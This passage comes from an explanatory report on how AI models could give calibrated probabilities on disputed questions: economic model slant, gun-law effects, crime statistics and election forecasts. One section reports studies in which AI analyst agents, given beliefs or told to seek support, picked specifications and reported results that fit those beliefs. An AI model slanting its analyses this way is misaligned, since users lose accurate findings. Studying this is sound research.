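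The direction of the errors is a better test. The imaginary model wrongly predicts a pro-intervention result about as often as a pro-market one. The 20 real models made, on average, about four more errors towards intervention than towards the market for every 100 errors. So there seems to be a modest slant beyond the base rate. It varied a lot between models, from 17 extra errors per 100 towards intervention for Qwen 3-8B to 10 towards the market for Claude Opus 4.6.

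The imaginary model's pro-intervention answers are right 70% of the time and its pro-market answers only 60%. It would therefore be a mistake for a user to discount its pro-intervention answers after hearing that models favour intervention.

An answer counts as "right" here if it agrees with a published paper. If journals prefer findings that favour intervention, a model with the same slant will look accurate, and a model that is more accurate about the economy will seem to lean towards the market. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be skewed by what gets studied and published. Their test therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 is less biased than the other models or biased in the opposite direction. The stability test for sycophancy can't settle this either, because a slant of this kind is the same for every user.

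### AI agents as the many analysts

AI agents can now write and run a statistical analysis on their own, so researchers have begun to repeat many-analysts studies with them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used the same immigration survey. They assigned some agents pro-immigration beliefs and others anti-immigration beliefs, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

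The two groups of agents reached opposite conclusions on average, with a gap of 0.020 between their estimates. Miao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.028 between the human camps, although that is a raw difference of the kind that Auspurg and Brüderl consider indistinguishable from zero. The agents' gap is much better established, and it persisted, at 0.008, even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

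The computer logged every step, so we can see how the gap arose. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each group explored methods that suited its beliefs, and diverged further when each picked a final result. When both found the same negative correlation, the anti-immigration agent reported it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it and added controls. Either response can be reasonable. Human experts trained in statistics reviewed 40 of the agents' analyses, including some on other topics, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 78% of them.

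Stated beliefs mattered much less in another experiment. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including one from American election surveys. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted its conclusions only modestly. But agents that the researchers had encouraged to hunt for supporting results backed the hypothesis more often than sceptical ones, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The two studies may differ because the agents in the immigration study had 100 results to choose from.

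AI agents that check each other's work don't necessarily converge on the truth. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and found that written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the spread of their estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but mostly because they copied those reports. So when a model's agents agree after seeing each other's answers, the agreement may come from copying.

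The spread of estimates is more useful than a forced agreement. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, all of which had passed an AI review. About 71% of the estimates were negative, and the median was very close to zero. Measuring immigration by the stock of immigrants made a negative estimate much more likely, and measuring it by the flow made a positive one more likely. Anyone can use a collection like this to check whether a published estimate is typical or an outlier. Of the human teams' estimates, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of the agents' estimates.

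The 71% isn't a probability that immigration reduces support, because the analyses all use the same data and nobody knows which are best. The mix of results also depends on which beliefs the researchers gave the agents. But the collection cost about $100, so an AI company could easily produce one for each of the disputed questions its users ask most often. Its model could then answer a question about immigration and the welfare state by saying, "The effect is probably close to zero. Studies of immigrants' share of the population tend to find slightly lower support for social programmes, and studies of recent changes in that share tend to find slightly higher support."

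## Gun laws: probabilities that no event will settle

Whether a gun law saved lives is a factual question, but no later event will settle it, because nobody can observe the same state in the same years without the law. Researchers have still published probabilities on such questions.

The best-known figures come from the research organisation RAND, which spent ten years reviewing evidence on American gun laws. The final edition of its review, announced in January (RAND, 2026), covers 18 kinds of law and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND grades the evidence for each effect, and its highest grade is "supportive". According to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), it had given that grade to evidence on two kinds of law by 2020. Child-access laws, which penalise owners who leave guns where children can reach them, reduce firearm injuries and deaths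 among children. Stand-your-ground laws, which give more legal protection to people who use lethal force in self-defence, increase firearm homicides. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that in the fourth edition RAND gave the same grade to the finding that minimum ages for buying a gun reduce firearm suicides among young people.

Like the CIA's "low confidence" about a lab leak, these grades describe the quality of the evidence. They don't give the size of an effect or the probability that it exists. Those estimates are in RAND's own statistical studies.

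### From death records to a probability

*Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effects of three kinds of law: child-access laws, stand-your-ground laws, and right-to-carry laws, which stop officials from refusing concealed-carry permits at their own discretion. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to ten laws and to deaths from 1979 to 2019.

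The 2024 analysis first predicts each state's firearm death rate for each year. The prediction uses the state's rates in the previous two years, the national change that year, and 28 state characteristics, such as gun ownership, violent crime and which party is in power. The model then estimates how far death rates departed from the predictions in the five years after a law took effect. If a state was predicted to have 1,000 deaths in the fifth year and had 940, that would suggest that its law reduced deaths by 6%, assuming nothing else had changed. One state's departure could easily be due to chance, so the model combines all the states that passed the same law.

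The researchers then do a Bayesian analysis. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to a law's possible effects before taking the death records into account. Their prior is centred on no change and gives a 95% chance that the effect is between an 18% fall and a 22% rise in deaths. They then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with the records. The probability that the law reduced deaths is the share of the updated distribution that lies below "no change".

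| Law | Probable effect on firearm deaths | Probability, 2020 | Probability, 2024 | Median estimate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child access | Fewer | 97% | 98% | 6% fewer |
| Right to carry | More | 87% | 84% | 5% more |
| Stand your ground | More | 77% | 86% | 3% more |

The right-to-carry figures for 2024 also cover laws that let people carry a concealed gun without a permit. The two studies come from the same team and analyze mostly the same deaths, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

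The usual alternative is to test whether an effect is statistically significant. Schell and colleagues point out that studies of state gun laws often have too little data to detect the effect of even a law that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year nationally. Readers can easily mistake "no significant effect" for "no effect". Stating a probability avoids that mistake, but it still needs to come with an estimate of the effect's size, as in the minimum-wage example. For child-access laws, there is an 80% chance that the reduction is between 2% and 9%.

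### Two camps of experts

The width of the prior comes from a survey of people who work on gun policy. Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, asked 173 researchers, advocates' nominees, commentators and congressional staff how 19 policies would affect ten outcomes. The respondents fell into a "restrictive" camp of 147, who mostly agreed with gun-control groups, and a "permissive" camp of 26, who mostly agreed with the National Rifle Association. The survey wasn't representative, so the sizes of the camps don't show which view is more common.

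The camps mostly wanted the same things, above all fewer firearm suicides and homicides, but disagreed about which laws would achieve this. The typical permissive expert thought that a stand-your-ground law would reduce firearm homicides by 5%, while the typical restrictive expert expected an increase. The dispute may therefore be mainly about facts, though Smart and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may skew their estimates to favor the laws they like. Experiments on how people read gun-control data, described in a later section, give reason to suspect that this happens.

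The survey also shows how much the choice of prior matters. In the table below, each expert's starting belief has a 95% range of about 10 points either side of what they expect, and the restrictive expert expects a 5% increase. Both figures are invented. The last column combines each prior with the evidence in the 2024 study, treating every spread as a bell curve.

| Prior belief about stand-your-ground laws | Chance of more firearm homicides, before the evidence | After |
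|---|---|---|
| RAND's prior: no change | 50% | 91% |
| Permissive expert: 5% fewer | 15% | about 60% |
| Restrictive expert: 5% more | 84% | about 95% |

Reasonable people can end up with figures other than RAND's 91%. A permissive expert could reason correctly from the same evidence and still think the question is fairly open, even though the evidence had raised that expert's probability from 15% to 60%. An AI model could report that change along with the final probability, to show readers on both sides how much the death records should count. The prior matters less for child-access laws. Someone who had expected a 5% increase in deaths, with the same range, would end up about 90% sure of a reduction.

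Some evidence already exists on one of the disagreements. If a law prevented 100 firearm suicides, the typical permissive expert expected 50 additional suicides by other means, and the typical restrictive expert expected four. In 2024, Schell and colleagues estimated effects on total suicides and homicides and found them somewhat smaller than the effects on firearm deaths, but generally similar. That fits the restrictive experts' expectation better.

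### What the 98% leaves out

The probabilities hold only "given the data, the model, and the priors", as Schell and colleagues put it. They leave out model error. For instance, a state might pass a child-access law just when parents there are becoming more worried about guns and would have locked them away anyway. None of the 28 characteristics would capture this, and the law would get the credit. If there is a 20% chance that something like this has spoiled the analysis, and the right answer in that case is 50%, then the 98% becomes

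0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88%.

The researchers tried other models and got broadly the same pattern, which is a reason to put the chance of error below 20%. But if the models all lack the same information, they will make the same mistake.

The study's most quoted result is that the most restrictive combination of laws goes with 20% fewer firearm deaths than the most permissive one, with a probability of 99%. This result comes from multiplying the estimates for six groups of laws, which assumes that each law has the same effect whatever other laws a state has. That assumption can't be tested with the data. Almost every state that allowed people to carry guns without a permit already had a stand-your-ground law, so nobody can separate the effect of having both. RAND accepts in a later essay, *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, that the field has no definitive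 solution to such problems.

The combined figure also obscures the estimates for background checks, which gun-control supporters would not welcome. Background checks had only a 31% chance of reducing total firearm deaths and a 17% chance of reducing firearm homicides. A model that quoted the 99% in answer to a question about background checks would badly mislead the user.

*Analysis of "Stand Your Ground" Self-defense Laws and Statewide Rates of Homicides* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) linked stand-your-ground laws to an 8–11% rise in homicides. RAND's median estimate was a 6% rise in firearm homicides. Both teams found an increase, but they compared many of the same states, so their estimates may share some errors.

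Gun-rights groups object to the project's funding. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, written for the Second Amendment Foundation, Williams says the results were predictable because the foundation of Laura and John Arnold, whom he calls anti-gun billionaires, has funded the project since 2018. Funding is a fair reason to examine a study more closely, but Schell and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published their data and code, so critics can rerun the analysis. A funder who wanted to promote gun control is also unlikely to have wanted the result on background checks.

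### Scoring against another group's judgement

None of these probabilities can ever get a Brier score, but researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome.

One way to score forecasts that no event will settle is to compare them with those of other good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides people with strong track records into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and the closest predictions earn the most. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this could work because forecasters who expect the others to aim for accuracy can best match them by doing the same.

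Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for being close to the true outcome, another for being close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

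| What could win the prize | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| (The superforecasters themselves) | −0.87 |

Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked about as well as predicting the truth. When people had to give a whole range of possibilities, it worked slightly less well, but still better than the lottery. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this differs slightly from the proposed method, because the participants predicted a separate elite panel instead of each other.

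The second test was closer to the gun-law problem. In August 2020, two teams, each with a dozen skilled forecasters, estimated how many American COVID deaths each of thirteen policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a national mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths that year, and a mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent over 40,000.

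Those estimates can't be checked, but the teams also forecast how many people would die if policy didn't suddenly change, and those forecasts can be compared with the actual deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters could have been right about masks and wrong about the total. Still, a correlation of 0.83 between the teams doesn't show that their estimates were accurate.

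Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may adjust their answers because they expect the other group to be biased. They may leave out something they know if they doubt the other group knows it. Everyone may settle for the result of a quick search, or friends in different groups may agree on answers in advance. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that their answers had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually only slightly.

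On a political question, the most serious of these is that each group may expect the other to be biased. If RAND's restrictive experts formed both groups, each group would do best to predict what restrictive experts think. The same would happen in a tournament of permissive experts, and in each tournament the two groups would agree. Each group therefore needs to be politically mixed, with members chosen for their records on questions that resolved. Two copies of the same AI model would be a particularly bad pair, since they share their training.

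### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, needs no panel of proven forecasters. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = logarithm of (actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 100 experts say whether a law reduced firearm deaths and predict what share of the group will say yes. Their average prediction is 25%, but 40% say yes, so each "yes" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% say no, compared with an average prediction of 75%, so each "no" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. The experts also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

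The method relies on people who hold an opinion usually thinking it is more common than other people do. An expert who privately believes that the law worked should therefore expect "yes" to be a more common answer than the experts predict on average. She then does best by answering "yes", provided that the others are honest too.

Some researchers go further and treat the surprisingly common answer as the one most likely to be true. They hope that people who know something unusual also know that most others don't. But on a political question, an answer can be surprisingly common for other reasons. If permissive experts keep quiet at conferences, their colleagues will underestimate how many there are, and the method will pick the permissive answer whether or not it is right. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that the method applies to almost any topic, including the morality of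 abortion. That is a drawback here, because the method would pick an answer even to a question of values.

It is also hard to explain. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer, and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. Most are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their reward, so the reward does little to encourage honesty. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in policy or business.

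### Checking that the answers fit together

Some sets of probabilities must be wrong whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives these answers about a child-access law:

- It reduced firearm deaths: 70%.
- It reduced them by at least 5%: 45%.
- It reduced them by at least 10%: 55%.

Any reduction of at least 10% is also a reduction of at least 5%, so the third probability can't be higher than the second. If the model bought and sold bets paying $1 at these prices, someone could buy the 5% bet for 45 cents, sell the 10% bet for 55 cents, and make at least 10 cents whatever the law's effect. Daniel Paleka and colleagues have proposed testing language models this way, using the bettor's guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent the answers are.

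The same check works on human estimates. In the 2024 study, the median estimates for waiting periods before buying a gun are 2% fewer firearm suicides, 1% fewer firearm homicides and 5% fewer firearm deaths overall. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all firearm deaths, so these can't all be right. The mismatch doesn't mean the researchers made an error, because they estimated each outcome separately and every estimate has a wide range. But a model that cites the 5% figure to a user should check it against the other two and give a range that includes much smaller effects.

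More consistent models are probably somewhat more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions also made its answers more consistent. But a model can easily be consistent without knowing anything. Answers of 90%, 80% and 70% to the three questions above would pass a consistency check, and so would answers of 10%, 5% and 2%.

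### Nearby questions that do resolve

A forecaster can also build a record on similar questions that somebody will answer. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only some claims are checked. If each study has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, the forecaster's expected penalty is a fifth of the usual one, but the honest probability still minimises it. This incentive fails if the forecaster can guess which studies nobody will repeat.

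A model could predict the results of gun-law studies before they appear. For example, someone who knew only the 2020 probability for stand-your-ground laws, 77%, could have forecast the 2024 probability and been scored against the actual figure, 86%. Scores over many studies would show whether the model understands the research. But if all the studies shared a flaw, a model that had learned to predict the flaw's effect on the results would score well too.

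Results of experiments are a better target, because random assignment removes most of the doubt about cause. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, and of 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished and so couldn't have been in its training data. That is impressive for a model that is now old, but the correlation shows only that GPT-4 tended to predict larger effects where the measured effects were larger. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The experiments also measured what people said after reading something, which is very different from how many people die in the five years after a state changes its law.

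### Why conditional markets mislead

The last substitute is a pair of conditional betting markets. In one, traders would bet on how many firearm deaths a state will have if it passes a law, and in the other, on how many it will have if it doesn't. They would get their money back in the market whose condition wasn't met. The difference between the two prices isn't necessarily the effect of the law.

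Scott Alexander explains the problem with this in a note to the Astral Codex Ten post on AI forecasters. Suppose Democrats want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (AOC) would be the stronger presidential candidate. A forecaster might reason that the party would nominate AOC, a socialist, mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. The forecaster would then give the party a 90% chance of winning if it nominates AOC and 50% if it nominates Newsom, even though Newsom might be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

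Some invented chances of winning roughly reproduce those figures:

| | Newsom | AOC |
|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 95% | 92% |
| Without a crisis | 48% | 40% |
| If 95% of AOC's nominations, but 5% of Newsom's, come in a crisis | 50% | 89% |

Newsom does better in the first two rows and much worse in the third. A party that followed the market would choose the weaker candidate.

Prediction markets on gun laws have the same problem. If states tend to pass child-access laws after a rise in shootings, market prices will imply more deaths with the law than without it, even if every trader believes that the law saves lives. If the states that pass these laws already have few guns, the prices will make the law look more effective than traders believe it is. The price difference would measure the law's effect if states received the law at random, but legislatures choose whether to pass it.

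Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. A user can ask an AI model to make the same assumption. Its answer will address the right question, but nobody can grade it, and a market can't settle a bet on it. FutureSearch, which builds an AI forecaster, added questions with this assumption after reading a draft of Alexander's post.

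An AI company could still run the other checks on its model's answers about gun laws. If the model said that a child-access law has a 90% chance of reducing firearm deaths, probably by 2–9%, the company could test whether this estimate fits the model's answers about suicides and homicides and is close to the median of a politically mixed panel of good forecasters. It could also publish the model's record at predicting new experiments. An estimate that passed both tests would be coherent and in line with good forecasters' views, but it could still be wrong, as the two COVID teams' forecasts of total deaths were.

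## Crime trends and the gaps in official statistics

The crime figures that the US government publishes every year are estimates, as are figures for the lives saved by a gun law, and the two national sources have sometimes shown opposite trends. The evidence is also much better for some crimes than for others, so an honest answer to "Is crime falling in the United States?" needs separate probabilities for different crimes.

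### Two ways of counting crime

The FBI adds up the crimes that police agencies record. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), another part of the Justice Department, runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people in a representative sample of households about crimes against them in the past six months.

The FBI can't count crimes that nobody reports to the police. According to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025), victims reported about 57% of aggravated assaults in 2023, but only 41% of simple assaults, which are less serious. The National Crime Victimization Survey counts many of the unreported crimes, but it omits murder because it relies on interviews with victims. It also excludes crimes against businesses, children under 12, homeless people, and people in prisons or nursing homes.

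The two sources also define "violent crime" differently. The FBI counts murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The survey's total includes simple assaults, which made up 71% of it in 2025. BJS also publishes a rate for serious violence, which excludes simple assaults and is closer to the FBI's measure.

The police count can fall while the true number of crimes stays the same. For example, if the share of aggravated assaults that victims report to police dropped from 57% to 52%, the police count would fall by 9%. Lauritsen and Lopez add that police departments with fewer officers may record fewer crimes.

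The sources conflicted most sharply over 2022. The FBI first reported that violent crime had fallen by about 2% from the year before. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) shows that the survey's rate of serious violence rose by 75%, from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people. Part of that jump comes from timing, because BJS counts a crime in the year of the interview, and an assault from late 2021 often went into the 2022 figures. When Lauritsen and Lopez assigned each crime to the year it happened, the survey's rate for 2021 was about 30% higher than before the change.

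Politicians could cite whichever source suited them. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that violent crime had risen 43% since he left office. *Donald Trump said violent crime spiked 43% under Biden-Harris* (Jacobson, 2024) traced the figure to the survey's change from 2020 to 2022, when the FBI's data showed a decline. Starting from 2020 made the increase larger, because the survey's rate of serious violence had dropped from 7.3 to 5.6 that year.

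### The missing agencies of 2021

In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the monthly totals that many police departments had always sent, and required a detailed record of each incident. Many departments, including those in New York and Los Angeles, hadn't switched, so the share of the population that reporting agencies covered fell from about 95% to 65%.

The FBI fills such gaps with estimates based on comparable places, as PolitiFact explains. That works fairly well when 5% of the country is missing but is much less reliable when 35% is missing, including the two largest cities. BJS now publishes error ranges for estimates based on police data, and the range for violent crime in 2021 is nearly seven times as wide as the one for 2024. The FBI later resumed accepting the old format, and coverage recovered.

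In 2024 the FBI revised its counts for both 2021 and 2022. The Washington Times (2024) printed the old and new totals:

| Violent crimes | First published | Revised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,253,716 | 1,197,930 | −55,786 |
| 2022 | 1,232,428 | 1,256,671 | +24,243 |
| Change from 2021 to 2022 | −1.7% | +4.9% | |

The revision turned a 2.1% fall into a 4.5% rise, adjusted for population growth. The FBI's press release didn't mention the change. John Lott, a researcher who had served in Trump's Justice Department, made it public in an article for RealClearInvestigations (2024) three weeks before the presidential election. Trump's campaign said Trump had been right, and House Republicans said the FBI had "intentionally misled" Americans.

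Lott wrote that the new data showed 80,029 more violent crimes in 2022 than in 2021. The table shows an increase of 58,741. Lott's figure is the sum of the revisions to the 2021 and 2022 counts, and 70% of it comes from the lower count for 2021. The House Oversight Committee made the same mistake when it accused the FBI of leaving 1,699 murders out of its first count for 2022. FactCheck.org explains in *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* that the FBI had added 625 murders to 2022 and removed 1,074 from 2021.

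The FBI said its first figure for 2021 had included extra estimates for the missing agencies, while the revised figure used only data that agencies had sent in. Adam Gelb, head of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, told FactCheck.org that there was no evidence of political interference, but that the FBI "could've handled this much better". The critics' complaint about secrecy was fair. Even the crime analyst Jeff Asher, who defended the FBI, had asked a year earlier why its revisions were so large and got no answer.

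Asher advises ignoring 2021 altogether. The FBI now agrees that its 2021 estimates aren't nationally representative and can't be compared with other years. The rates in its latest report add up to 389.2 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2020 and 389.5 in 2022. The police data therefore support neither the fall that Democrats had cited nor the surge that Republicans announced. A model asked in 2023 whether violent crime had fallen the year before should have given a probability close to 50%.

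### Did Washington's police misclassify crimes?

In August 2025 Trump put the Washington, DC, police department under federal control for a month, saying that crime there was an emergency. Local officials replied that crime was already falling. The police union alleged that supervisors had told officers to record serious crimes as lesser ones, and the federal government accused the department of manipulating its figures.

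In December, a report from the House Oversight Committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to keep crime figures low, which Smith denied. The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and found a significant number misclassified, which made crime look lower than it was. She didn't bring criminal charges.

The same month, Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general to investigate. The findings, which cover 2015 to 2025, describe a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls (Fields, 2026). In 2013 the department had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed its crime reporting, and classification errors then went uncorrected. The inspector general did not report any fraud or intent. The Washington Examiner nevertheless headlined its article *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the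 Left pinned against Trump* (Crozier, 2026).

Whether the errors were deliberate matters more for the police chief's reputation than for the trend. If police always record 10% of aggravated assaults as simple assaults, the count is too low every year but the percentage change is right. For misclassification alone to produce a 9% fall, the share they misclassify would have to rise from 10% to about 18%. An audit is therefore most useful for judging the trend if it gives the error rate for each year.

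Washington is also too small to change the national trend much. If its police had hidden 5,000 violent crimes in 2025 and none in 2024, counting them would raise the national total for 2025 by less than half a percent. Someone who asks about Washington itself should get a much less confident answer about assaults than about murders.

### What the published ranges cover

At least four kinds of error can affect a crime trend, and the published ranges cover only some of them:

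| Source of error | Figures affected | Covered by a published range? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: BJS interviews only some households | Survey | Yes |
| Agencies that send no data | Police | In BJS's estimates, but not in the FBI's annual totals |
| Crimes that victims don't report | Police | No |
| Misclassification or manipulation | Police | No |

Even a range that accounts for missing agencies can be too narrow. Asher points out that the FBI's revised figure for 2021 fell outside the 95% range that the FBI and BJS first published for that year.

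The gaps in the table can make police data look more precise than they are. For 2024, Remrey and Tinney give a 95% range of 3.62 to 3.68 violent crimes per 1,000 people in the police data, and 7.4 to 10.4 in the survey. A model that weighted each source by how narrow its published range is would hardly use the survey. But of the two, only the survey can show whether victims have stopped calling the police.

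Lott suggested that victims had become less likely to report crimes because they expected little from police and prosecutors. In the survey, victims said they had reported 52% of serious violence in 2021, 48% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. These percentages have large sampling errors, but they do not support the idea that police figures fell after 2022 because victims were reporting less.

### The latest figures

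Both sources show that crime fell in 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that murder fell 18.1% and violent crime fell 9.3%. Its data came from agencies covering 96.2% of the population, including every city of a million people or more. The murder rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936.

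Other counts of police data fit this. In January 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice forecast that 2025 might turn out to have the lowest homicide rate in more than a century. In the first quarter of 2026, homicides in 67 large police jurisdictions were 17.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Axios' *Violent crime rates plunge in America's big cities* (2026). The Real-Time Crime Index, which collects monthly figures from hundreds of police agencies, is another useful check on the FBI, and Asher listed it in 2024 among several sources that showed the same trend. But all of these sources rely on police departments, so their agreement can't rule out errors in how police record crimes.

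The survey doesn't share that weakness. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report that serious violence fell from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, and all violence from 28.7 to 25.7. They also give standard errors, which measure how much each rate could be off because of sampling. For serious violence these are 1.00 in 2024 and 0.52 in 2025. Treating the two years' samples as independent, the fall divided by its standard error is

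(9.9 − 7.4) / √(1.00² + 0.52²) = 2.2.

For someone who started with no view about the direction, that gives about a 99% probability that serious violence fell, counting only sampling error. The fall in all violence is 1.2 times its standard error, which gives about 88%. BJS doesn't count this fall as statistically significant, but as with the gun laws, that doesn't mean nothing changed.

The size of the fall in serious violence is much less certain. The estimate is a 25% fall, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 47%. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department called it the largest decline since 1973, but the range is too wide to establish whether it was.

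BJS also redesigned the survey, and the new version finds more crime. Anyone who mixes figures from the two versions, including an AI model, can get the trend wrong. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) used the old version and gave a rate of 23.3 for all violence in 2024. Comparing that with the new version's 25.7 for 2025 suggests a 10% rise, but the new version alone shows a 10% fall. Asher notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that the new figures can't be compared with any year before 2024.

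### An answer with three probabilities

Murder statistics deserve the most confidence. The Marshall Project (2023) notes that people almost always report murders to the police. Police also can't easily record a murder as a minor crime, and death certificates provide a count that doesn't come from police departments. The FBI revises its murder counts, sometimes substantially. Asher found that it had raised the total for 2005 by 6%. But to erase the fall in 2025, it would have to raise that year's count by 22% while leaving 2024 unchanged. A probability above 99% seems right for the claim that murders fell in 2025.

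The FBI would have to raise its 2025 count by 10% to erase the fall in violent crime reported to the police. Its revision for 2022 was 2%. Police may have recorded a smaller share of the crimes people reported, but the survey also shows a fall in serious violence. A probability of about 97% is reasonable for the claim that reported violent crime fell in 2025.

Estimates of all violence, including assaults that nobody reported, depend almost entirely on the survey. Only 53% of eligible households took part in 2025, and a lapse in government funding stopped the interviews in October and November. If we allow a 20% chance, as in the gun-law example, that problems like these have spoiled the comparison, the probability falls from 88% to 80%.

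The 97% and the 20% are judgements, and other people could defend slightly different ones. A model that accepted them could answer:

> Murder almost certainly fell in 2025 (over 99%), by about 18%. Death certificates showing no such fall would change my mind. Violent crime reported to the police very probably fell too (97%), by about 9%. I'd be less sure if audits in many cities found that police had misclassified far more crimes in 2025 than in 2024. Violence overall, including unreported minor assaults, probably fell (80%), but perhaps only slightly. The final survey figures, due in 2027, could raise or lower that probability.

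The next section looks at whether admitting this much uncertainty costs trust.

The model could be more confident if the user was also asking about theft, because property crime fell by 12.4% in the FBI's data and by 19% in the survey, far more than sampling error could explain. The answer would also be different for a longer period. The FBI's rate of aggravated assault was lower in 2025 than in 2019 but higher than in 2013–2015, and the survey's redesign rules out a direct comparison with any of those years.

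The political camps have partly switched positions on the FBI's crime figures since 2024, when Trump called them "fake". In the 2026 report, the FBI's director credits the bureau and its partners with "crush[ing] violent crime". The report also previews figures for the first half of 2026, which show murder down another 23%. KIRO 7 called the preview an unusual move a few months before the midterm elections. A model should apply the same doubts about agencies missing from the data and misclassified crimes whichever party cites the figures.

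An AI model should also separate the trend from its cause. The murder rate had already fallen from 6.6 per 100,000 in 2022 to 5.1 in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Being 99% sure that murder fell in 2025 therefore doesn't establish how much of the fall, if any, was due to his policies. That question is difficult for the same reason as the one about gun laws.

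## Election forecasts and official figures: how the public reads uncertainty

Just before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton anywhere from a 71% to a 99% chance of beating Donald Trump. Trump won, and many people concluded that the forecasters had been wrong. An AI model that states probabilities will face the same complaint, because some of the claims it calls likely will turn out to be false.

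The table shows four of the final forecasts. Lower Brier scores are better. The Independent reported the figures for FiveThirtyEight and the *New York Times*. HuffPost published its own in *It's Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016), and Sam Wang explained the Princeton Election Consortium's in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*

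| Forecaster | Clinton's chance | Brier score after Trump's win |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71.4% | 0.51 |
| *New York Times* | 85% | 0.72 |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 98–99% | 0.96–0.98 |

### What one result can show

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning in 2016, and HuffPost gave him 1.8%. A candidate with a 28.6% chance should win nearly three times in ten, so Trump's win doesn't show that FiveThirtyEight's forecast was wrong. It is much stronger evidence against HuffPost's, and favours FiveThirtyEight's over it by a Bayes factor of 0.286 / 0.018, or about 16. Compared with the *New York Times* forecast, the factor is only about 2. One result can discredit an extreme forecast, but it can't do much to separate two moderate ones, such as the 76% and 82% chances that Polymarket and Silver Bulletin gave Democrats of winning the Senate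 in 2026.

Counting correct calls can mislead because it ignores how confident the forecaster was. According to BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts*, the Princeton Election Consortium called 46 states correctly in 2016, one more than FiveThirtyEight, although its national probability was much further off.

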